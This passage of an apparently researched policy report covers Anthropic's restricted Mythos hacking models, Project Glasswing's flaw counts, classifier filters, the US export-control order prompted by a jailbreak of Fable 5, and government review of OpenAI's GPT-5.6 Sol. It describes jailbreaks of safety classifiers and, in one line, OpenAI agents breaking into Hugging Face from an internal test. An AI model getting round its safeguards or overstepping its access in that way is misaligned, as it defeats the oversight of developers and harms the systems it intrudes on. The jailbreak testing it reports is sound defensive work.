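| 6,202 | Apparently serious flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects | The model's own estimate |
| 1,094 | Flaws confirmed as serious, out of 1,752 checked from the 6,202 | Mostly six outside security firms |
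| 75 | Serious open-source flaws patched, out of 530 reported to maintainers | Anthropic |

The Firefox figure is the most reliable, since Mozilla makes the browser and had both found and fixed the flaws. It was more than ten times the number Mozilla had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The two searches covered different versions of the browser, and Mozilla may have put more effort into the second, so the increase does not show that Mythos Preview is ten times better.

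The total of more than 10,000 is much harder to judge. Software companies normally keep a flaw secret for up to 90 days so that the software's maker can fix it, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for publishing only totals and a few examples. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy about the data" and objected to having to take Anthropic's word for it. Keeping an unpatched flaw secret is reasonable, but it meant that nobody outside the programme could check its main result when that result was attracting the most attention.

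Anthropic reported that people had checked 1,752 apparently serious flaws from its own scan of open-source software, and that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the serious rating. The work then slowed at every step that needed a person. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, see whether a fix already exists, write a report and design a patch. Many of the maintainers who receive these reports are volunteers already swamped by poor AI-written ones, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

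The backlog grew over the following months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings as of 9 November, of which Anthropic's public ledger listed 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded 15 more fixes. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) brought the count to a wider audience.

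The ratio of 217 to 37,966 makes the programme look worse than it was, because most of the findings had not reached the public ledger and a maintainer cannot fix a flaw that nobody has reported. The ledger also seems to miss fixes. In September, Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that it listed 202 fixes, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its own dashboard. By 30 November, Anthropic was reporting 629 patches among 5,087 flaws in 680 projects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). About one in eight of those flaws had been patched, close to the one in seven reported in May, though the May figure covered only serious flaws.

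Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, also compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them serious, and the maintainers 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data, accepted only one of the first five flaws Mythos Preview reported to them. Figures based on the model's own ratings, such as the 6,202, should therefore be discounted heavily.

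Companies repairing their own code moved much faster than volunteers. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, an Anthropic product for scanning code, patched more than 2,100 flaws. They used Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale.

### Whether a cheaper model would have done

The Claude Security result supports one of Schneier's objections. He called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said it was untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he was right, the restriction kept little from attackers and gave Anthropic a great deal of publicity.

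The evidence is mixed on how far Mythos leads other models at finding flaws. Anthropic acknowledged in May that many public models could find large numbers of them, though not the most sophisticated. In November it launched a successor, Claude Mythos 5.2. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that an unnamed security firm had told Anthropic that one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm had tried. At least one other model had therefore found each of the rest. An attacker needs only one good flaw, so the bugs that other models can also find matter more than those only Mythos found.

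The case for the April restriction is stronger on exploits, where Opus 4.6 had shown almost no ability. AISI also found a similar jump in its simulated network attacks, so the case doesn't depend on Anthropic's word alone. Anthropic surely welcomed the publicity, but that doesn't make its warning false.

By November Anthropic's public models had largely caught up with its restricted ones. In a test of rediscovering 1,829 published flaws, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3%. The two were roughly level on Anthropic's other cyber tests, according to a footnote reported in Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Anyone can buy Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on, so by then the safeguards were the main difference between what vetted users and the public could use.

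### From 50 partners to a public version

On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware among the newly covered industries. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

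Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name the new organizations. The Financial Times learned that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, were among those with access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, having judged the safeguards ready.

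The two statements are hard to reconcile, though not impossible. On 2 June Anthropic had described the problem as making safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released a week later were deliberately imprecise, and it warned that they would block some harmless requests. Ending the restriction depended on whether the safeguards were good enough. Anthropic made that judgement without needing any outside body to agree, and it also wanted to sell the model.

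### One model under two names

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, and both use the same underlying model. Fable 5's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check each request for hacking, biology, chemistry and attempts by rivals to distil the model. When they flag a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Anthropic switches off the cyber classifiers for Mythos 5.

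Anthropic can sell one model on different terms to different people by choosing which classifiers to run. It planned a third version for biomedical researchers, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cyber classifiers on. These restrictions work only as long as nobody else obtains the weights.

In early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8, so most users would hardly notice the filters. The filters affected security professionals more. A product manager at Anthropic told Axios that some legitimate work would also go to the older model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

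In one of Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of cyberattack tasks, although nobody in that test tried to evade them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours. AISI made progress towards one in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks, and aimed to make them slow and expensive enough that it could catch the people using them. To help with this, it began keeping all Fable 5 and Mythos 5 traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers.

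Another explanation for the April restriction is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Capacity did affect the Fable 5 launch. Subscribers' plans were to include the model only until 22 June, after which subscribers would pay for use until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore it. Mythos Preview had also cost more than twice as much as its successors, which may mean that it was expensive to run. A shortage could therefore have made the April decision easier. But it cannot explain how Anthropic has restricted access since June, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same, $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and a company that only lacked computing power would have no reason to filter questions about hacking.

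The government's export-control order soon took both models offline. After access returned, Anthropic let some customers benefit from Mythos 5 without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (21 August 2026) explains that Claude Security customers with enterprise contracts can have the model scan their code. They receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit.

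Anthropic has also loosened its public filters. The company reports that Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, blocks about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and it considers the safeguards equally robust.

### OpenAI's wider circle of verified users

OpenAI started a pilot programme for defenders, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February, two months before Glasswing. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes the pilot, which began alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. One week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. They could apply to use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model that refuses fewer requests for legitimate security work.

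Applicants had to pass verification checks, and government agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). OpenAI offered $10 million in credits, a tenth of Anthropic's maximum, according to AI Magazine's *GPT 5.4-Cyber & OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber Programme*.

OpenAI wanted its tools "as widely available as possible while preventing misuse" (Axios, *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, 2026). It relied on identity checks and monitoring to keep attackers out, and described its aim as democratising defence. The argument for wide access has force because most of the organisations that attackers threaten have much smaller security teams than Apple or JPMorganChase, and a small team may need help more than a large one.

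Anthropic argued that a few organisations maintain software on which billions of people depend, so most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen partners. Each additional user adds less protection and one more account that somebody could steal or abuse.

Which approach is better depends largely on how well a company can tell defenders from attackers. The group that used Claude Code for espionage in 2025 had told the model it was doing defensive testing. Checking users' identities guards against that trick better than trusting what they type, but a state-backed group may be able to pass the check by using a real company's identity or inventing a company. The danger also grows with the model's ability, which is a reason to give wide access to moderately capable models and limit the strongest to a short list of users.

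OpenAI has in practice moved along that scale. On 7 May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber only as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to *GPT‑5.5とGPT‑5.5‑CyberでTrusted Access for Cyberを拡大* (2026), the Japanese version of its announcement. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to widen access and relax the model's cyber safeguards in stages through a programme called Daybreak.

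In October, by contrast, Anthropic opened its Cyber Verification Program to applicants for Mythos 5.1. The programme had previously covered only less capable models. Its three tiers are Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals on a paid plan can apply for Defense, and Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days.

### Who should choose the beneficiaries

Both companies were now deciding who could use the best tools in an industry. Axios called them kingmakers and reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Some had commercial reasons. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, two of the first partners, sell security products, and a competitor without the model might be unable to match what they build with it. Axios also pointed out that selective access lets the two AI companies earn money from abilities they consider too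 dangerous to sell to everyone.

If a general release was unsafe, someone had to choose who could use the model, and Anthropic knew it best. Its first choices are easy to defend, since a flaw in Windows or Linux affects nearly everyone. But Anthropic had published no test that an organisation left out in April could try to meet. The company seemed aware of the problem, and suggested at the launch that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be better placed to do such work in the medium term.

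Eight months later no such body had taken over, but the rules had become more explicit. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, lists the grounds on which the company may refuse them. Anthropic considers whether the work is defensive, whether it can confirm the applicant's identity, and whether a government could force the applicant to hand over access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police, and it can narrow or withdraw access after granting it.

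Anthropic and the US government jointly review each new organisation for Specialized Access, the highest tier. This partly answers the objection to a private company choosing alone, at least for Americans. But a hospital network or power company abroad needs the approval of a foreign company, working with a foreign government, to get the strongest version of a tool for finding flaws in its own systems.

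## The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

For eighteen days in June 2026, the US government restricted who could use Anthropic's two best models. On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before letting any foreign national use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with and without filters on hacking requests. Anthropic, which had launched both three days earlier, responded by switching them off for everyone. This was the first known use of US export controls on a specific frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

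### Three letters

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. Officials heard about it through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, and the company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

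Accounts of what came before the letter differ. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration held that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that the White House called the ban "a last resort". In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company said that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it, and that the administration contacted Anthropic on the Friday of the order. If that was the first contact, Anthropic had a few hours at most to try alternatives to a shutdown.

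Opposition grew over the next two weeks. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions about his evidence and legal authority. On 23 June, a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued to have the order struck down. Meanwhile, Anthropic's engineers were working with officials on a fix.

In his second letter, dated 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff to access Mythos 5. In his third, on 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

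| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On general sale | Open to a small group of vetted defenders |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for approved US organisations |
| 30 June | Controls lifted, on sale again from 1 July | Controls lifted, but Anthropic still coordinates wider access with the government |

After 30 June, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to partners abroad, but it continued to decide with the government which partners would regain access.

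### How a rule about foreigners reached everyone

A company under an export licence requirement must get government permission before sending a controlled item to a given country or person. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides most applications for these licences. The requirement usually comes from published rules that apply to every exporter.

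BIS can also require a single company to get a licence for certain transactions by privately sending it an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that these letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review licence applications, according to S&P Global (2026). BIS can therefore issue them quickly and with few people's agreement.

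The order covered every way of transferring the two models, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic could not send them out of the United States, and nobody could move them between foreign countries or transfer them within one. The order also covered "deemed exports", which are releases of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. US law treats these as exports because that person may take the knowledge home. On this reading, an Indian engineer who opened Mythos 5 at Anthropic's San Francisco office would have received an export.

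In principle, Americans in the United States could keep using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and blocking users outside the country would not have been enough, because the order also covered, for example, a Canadian in Boston. Checking was even harder for business customers. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that a company may build a model into its internal tools, so that requests from staff of any nationality reach Anthropic through one connection. The order took effect at once and carried criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could have applied for licences, but hardly for each foreign user of a product that it said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

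Reddie, a public-policy scholar at Berkeley, adds that a complete shutdown may have served a political purpose. It made the order's drawbacks visible to Americans. Given the deadline, though, the practical explanation is enough to account for the shutdown on the first night.

### Whether export law covers the use of a model

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Lutnick cited the danger of diversion to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern.

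Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of this reasoning. Its first objection is that Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send requests to Anthropic's servers and get answers back. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. Those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power.

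It is also unclear exactly what the department was controlling. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered model weights but not the models themselves. Export law defines "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick's letter didn't identify that item.

The military-intelligence regulation is tied to particular countries, but the order applied to all foreigners, including British and Canadian citizens. Mayer Brown found no precedent for such a broad reach. The firm did concede that the models' reported hacking ability gave the government some factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services.

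In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether the department had consulted other agencies or given public notice. The 2018 act provides for both before the department identifies an emerging technology. Kessler confirmed in July that no interagency review had taken place and said the law required none.

Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, argued in its suit that the order exceeded the department's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after the company sued, before the argument had got far. Judging by the published analysis, the government's position on remote access looks weak, but a company that ignored such a letter while waiting for a court ruling would risk prosecution.

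### The evidence about the jailbreak

On the first night, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the Amazon technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The flaws in the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed were few, minor and already known. The government had given only verbal evidence, and Lutnick's letter did not explain the national security concern in any detail.

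Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, published on 30 June 2026, reports that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which the company had not mentioned on 12 June. It also reports that weaker models could do the same work. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit reproduced it, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

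Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, led a group of security specialists who took Anthropic's side. Their *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026), which more than 80 people signed, argued that any model meant to write secure code has to be able to tell whether code is insecure, that other models could repeat Amazon's results, and that no real risk justified the order. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that Fable 5 could produce a proof of concept, a demonstration that a flaw is exploitable, which helps defenders and attackers alike. He said that only the Mythos models could turn such a demonstration into a complete automated attack.

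The signatories know the field well, but their letter is not quite an independent check. They said their account of the research reflected their understanding of it, and one of them had received the paper privately from Anthropic, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*.

Anthropic's comparison shows that other models could produce the results in Amazon's report. Officials also had to consider whether a more determined user could have got more out of Fable 5 with the same technique, which the comparison does not rule out. Anthropic said the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, but an outsider would need the technique to test that.

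The government's evidence is harder still to judge. Kessler denied that a call from Jassy had prompted the order. He said the order was based on the department's own evaluation of the risks, and when members pressed him, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

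Neither that evaluation nor Amazon's paper is public. The government had not disclosed the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined its legal basis. Most of what outsiders know about the order's wording comes from reporters who saw a copy.

### The case for acting first

A defence of the order can start from Anthropic's own warnings. In April the company withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. In June it put a model of the same class on general sale, relying heavily on filters to block that ability. Within three days officials learned that researchers had got past some of the filters, and they could not yet know how far the bypass went. If it proved serious, waiting could let foreign intelligence services collect working attacks that nobody could take back, whereas acting on a trivial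 bypass would deprive customers of a product for a while. When the stakes are that uneven, officials can reasonably act on thin evidence. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, put the point more harshly, writing that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

This argument supports a stop of a few days while experts examine the bypass. It gets weaker with each week, and it doesn't justify withholding the written evidence from the company that has to repair the fault. It also fits the order's terms badly. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and the order covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users had no cyber filters to bypass. Fear of foreign intelligence explains the inclusion of Mythos 5 better than the jailbreak does.

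The order may also have done little to keep others from getting the same hacking ability, since comparable models stayed on sale. According to Lawfare, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict those models similarly. William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at the Commerce Department, saw no clearly right answer to the general problem of how strict controls should be. He wrote in *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, a column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that overly loose controls let rivals obtain dangerous technology, while overly strict ones cut the industry's income and push buyers towards foreign alternatives.

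Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. In February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using the company's models after it refused contract terms that would have allowed their use for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. However, the Commerce Department let the models return once Anthropic had changed its filters, and during the same month the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of a new model. Officials may have had a real concern and acted on it faster because they were hostile to the company.

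Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything new. That seems right, because Anthropic and its critics in government both know that testers will find some way past any current filter. A workable law would therefore have to define how serious a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Stamos and the other signatories, who did not all favour regulation, asked that any rules at least give companies time to fix a problem before enforcement.

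### What continued during the eighteen days

Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other older models stayed on sale throughout, as did GPT-5.5. The order did not cover training, and Anthropic remained free to work on its next model.

From 12 June, the order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The second letter restored their access to Mythos 5 but did not change the controls on Fable 5, so for four days they could legally use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, but not Fable 5, the public version. The order never covered American employees in the United States. Anthropic knows who its employees are, so it could have kept the models running for them, but it has said only that it removed access for users and customers.

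Kahn reported that Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, speculated that people worried about catastrophic risk from AI might welcome the order because it could slow development. The order was aimed at access, but as a side effect it probably slowed Anthropic a little by shutting foreign researchers out of the company's best tools and taking up its engineers' time. The AI critic Gary Marcus expected a more lasting effect because he thought Chinese-born researchers at American companies would decide to go home.

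### What Anthropic gave in return

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the Amazon technique and reported that it blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic maintained that the technique had only ever unlocked routine defensive work, so customers were being inconvenienced by a fix that the company itself considered barely necessary.

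In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick listed three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. The precise terms are not public. Anthropic published its own, longer list of promises:

- It will give designated agencies earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards that go with them.
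- It will tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will assign staff and computing power to joint research.
- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. An agreed scale would have given both sides something specific to argue about on 12 June, although the companies writing it have an interest in which jailbreaks are rated serious.

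Reinsch had expected the dispute to end roughly this way, with Anthropic adding defences until officials were satisfied. He also warned that no technical fix of this kind is permanent. The next jailbreak could reopen the matter, and Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane noted that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

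Lutnick addressed the letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, rather than to Dario Amodei, its chief executive, with whom the administration had quarrelled. In September Lutnick said that the government trusted the company again. "They've done what we asked," he said in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026).

Officially, the United States still had no licensing of AI models. An executive order of 2 June had ruled out any mandatory licence or preclearance requirement, and R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the Fable order was just such a requirement. Lutnick's wording gives the objection some support, since he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, as GovConWire reported. When a congressman asked Kessler in July what would make the next company submit its model voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our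 disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not.

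## Government review before release: GPT-5.6 Sol and the June 2026 executive order

In July 2026, US companies were still submitting new models to the government under officially voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and an executive order that expressly created no licensing requirement. But by then OpenAI had kept its best model from the public for thirteen days because officials had asked it to.

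### Testing by agreement

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before their public release and can continue testing them afterwards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Companies often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards might hide. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified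 settings.

CAISI could examine a model but could not block its release. On the day CAISI announced the agreements, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) cited a New York Times report that the White House was considering a stronger, formal government role in vetting every new model before sale. Some officials wanted the government to see models first without being able to block them.

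Much of the pressure came from people worried about banks. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent feared what Claude Mythos could do to the financial sector, and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles took his concerns seriously. That helps explain why the Treasury has a leading role in an order about AI and hacking.

The draft order asked companies for up to 90 days of access. Industry representatives objected that this would slow their releases, and the signed version allows 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* (2026). Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut a minor win for the industry and for advocates such as David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on technology. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive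 Order* (2026), an analysis from the lobbying firm BGR, he said the rest of the order was largely unchanged from the draft.

The industry's objection to a 90-day review had some merit. According to a tracker cited by R&D World (2026), the median gap between one leading company's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in 2026. At that pace, a 90-day review would often have lasted longer than the model remained its company's newest. Even a 30-day review would take up more than half the gap, although a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one.

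### What the order of 2 June provides for

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. News reports often simplified its terms, so this section relies on the text published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't define them. Trump told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability, with a threshold above which a model counts as covered. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides which models meet it. Developers may learn how their own models did, but the public cannot see the test. Since the benchmark measures only cyber capability, a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology would not be covered.

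The three bodies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Through it, a company can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

Many reports, including an Associated Press story that AsiaOne carried as *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), described the 30 days as coming before public release. But the gap between the first partner's access and public release can be long when a company releases a model in stages. Under the order, the government's review of Mythos Preview would have come before the first Project Glasswing partner got the model, about two months before the public could use anything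 of its class.

Thirty days is also a maximum. The order sets no minimum and no deadline for officials to answer, and it has no provision for what happens if they find a danger.

The order bars reading its section on model review as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". That clause limits only what the section authorises, and another clause preserves every power that agencies already hold by law. Lutnick could therefore impose a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later without breaching the order, provided export law allowed it. The R Street Institute complained that the action against Anthropic was just the kind of licence the order ruled out, but this is more convincing as a criticism of the policy than as a reading of the order. A company also could not sue to enforce the disclaimer, because the order creates no rights against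 the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says a voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too short. It also warns that gathering sensitive details of many models in federal systems would create a target for hackers.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

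Officials had until 1 August to design the framework, but they were already reviewing OpenAI's next model in June. On 24 June Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners at the government's request. In a memo the next day he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", as The Information first reported.

The request came from the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to Business Standard's *White House asks OpenAI to limit early release of GPT 5.6*. Lutnick spoke with Altman that Wednesday and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, a source told Axios in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the model's "Mythos-like" capability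 was the reason for stepping in.

OpenAI began discussing the release with officials before the action against Anthropic. That action may still have influenced OpenAI's answer, because the company had just seen a rival switch off two products at about ninety minutes' notice.

The preview began on Friday 26 June with roughly 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) presented three models: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. At first, only the selected partners had access to any of them. OpenAI described Terra as about as good as GPT-5.5, so the restriction also covered abilities that customers could already buy.

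The case for caution about Sol was stronger. It was competitive with Mythos Preview on an exploit-development benchmark while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and the building blocks of attacks but did not assemble a complete attack by itself, and OpenAI judged it below the Critical threshold. The company had also used more than 700,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a specialised AI chip) on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. It acknowledged that benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools, and gave this uncertainty as a reason of its own for releasing Sol in phases.

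OpenAI nevertheless objected to the government's part in the process. It wrote that such an arrangement should not become "the long-term default" because this keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as the quickest way to a general release. Altman told staff he had made the same objection to the government, according to *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold, 2026).

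OpenAI's public and private accounts of who chose the customers don't quite match. In public, it wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which might mean only that officials received a list. In his memo to employees, Altman described officials approving each customer. The memo is probably more reliable, since he was explaining how the preview would work in practice.

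CAISI carried out the evaluation, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. On 9 July the company began releasing GPT-5.6 to everyone. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration had approved the broad release. Altman said Lutnick, Bessent and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, took part. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns for OpenAI to resolve. He was more positive about the review than about officials choosing customers. He said a company with powerful models needs to be confident in its safety claims, or the world will "get uncomfortable very fast".

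He also confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing whether the government might take a stake in the company. If it did, the government would profit if a model it was reviewing succeeded, and could lose money when it cleared a competitor's model.

Review before release did nothing about the risk inside OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face from an internal test that same month.

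### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

On 14 July the White House launched a clearinghouse for software flaws, called Gold Eagle, as the order had required. It is meant to keep organisations from scanning the same software, check that reported flaws are real, and decide which to fix first. Project Glasswing had shown the need for this, since Anthropic and its partners were finding flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them. Teams of engineers from industry and government sort and repair the flaws, according to an official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The White House did not disclose which companies had joined.

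The clearinghouse had already begun receiving reports and would run on existing powers and resources, according to the announcement in EIN Presswire's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026). A few days earlier, the Congressional Research Service had noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the next year's budget.

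Three days after the launch, CNBC reported that the administration was also using the programme to dictate which companies could access new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to two people familiar with the matter (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The two developers would need official approval for the partners in Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. The White House called participation voluntary and denied that it approves AI releases.

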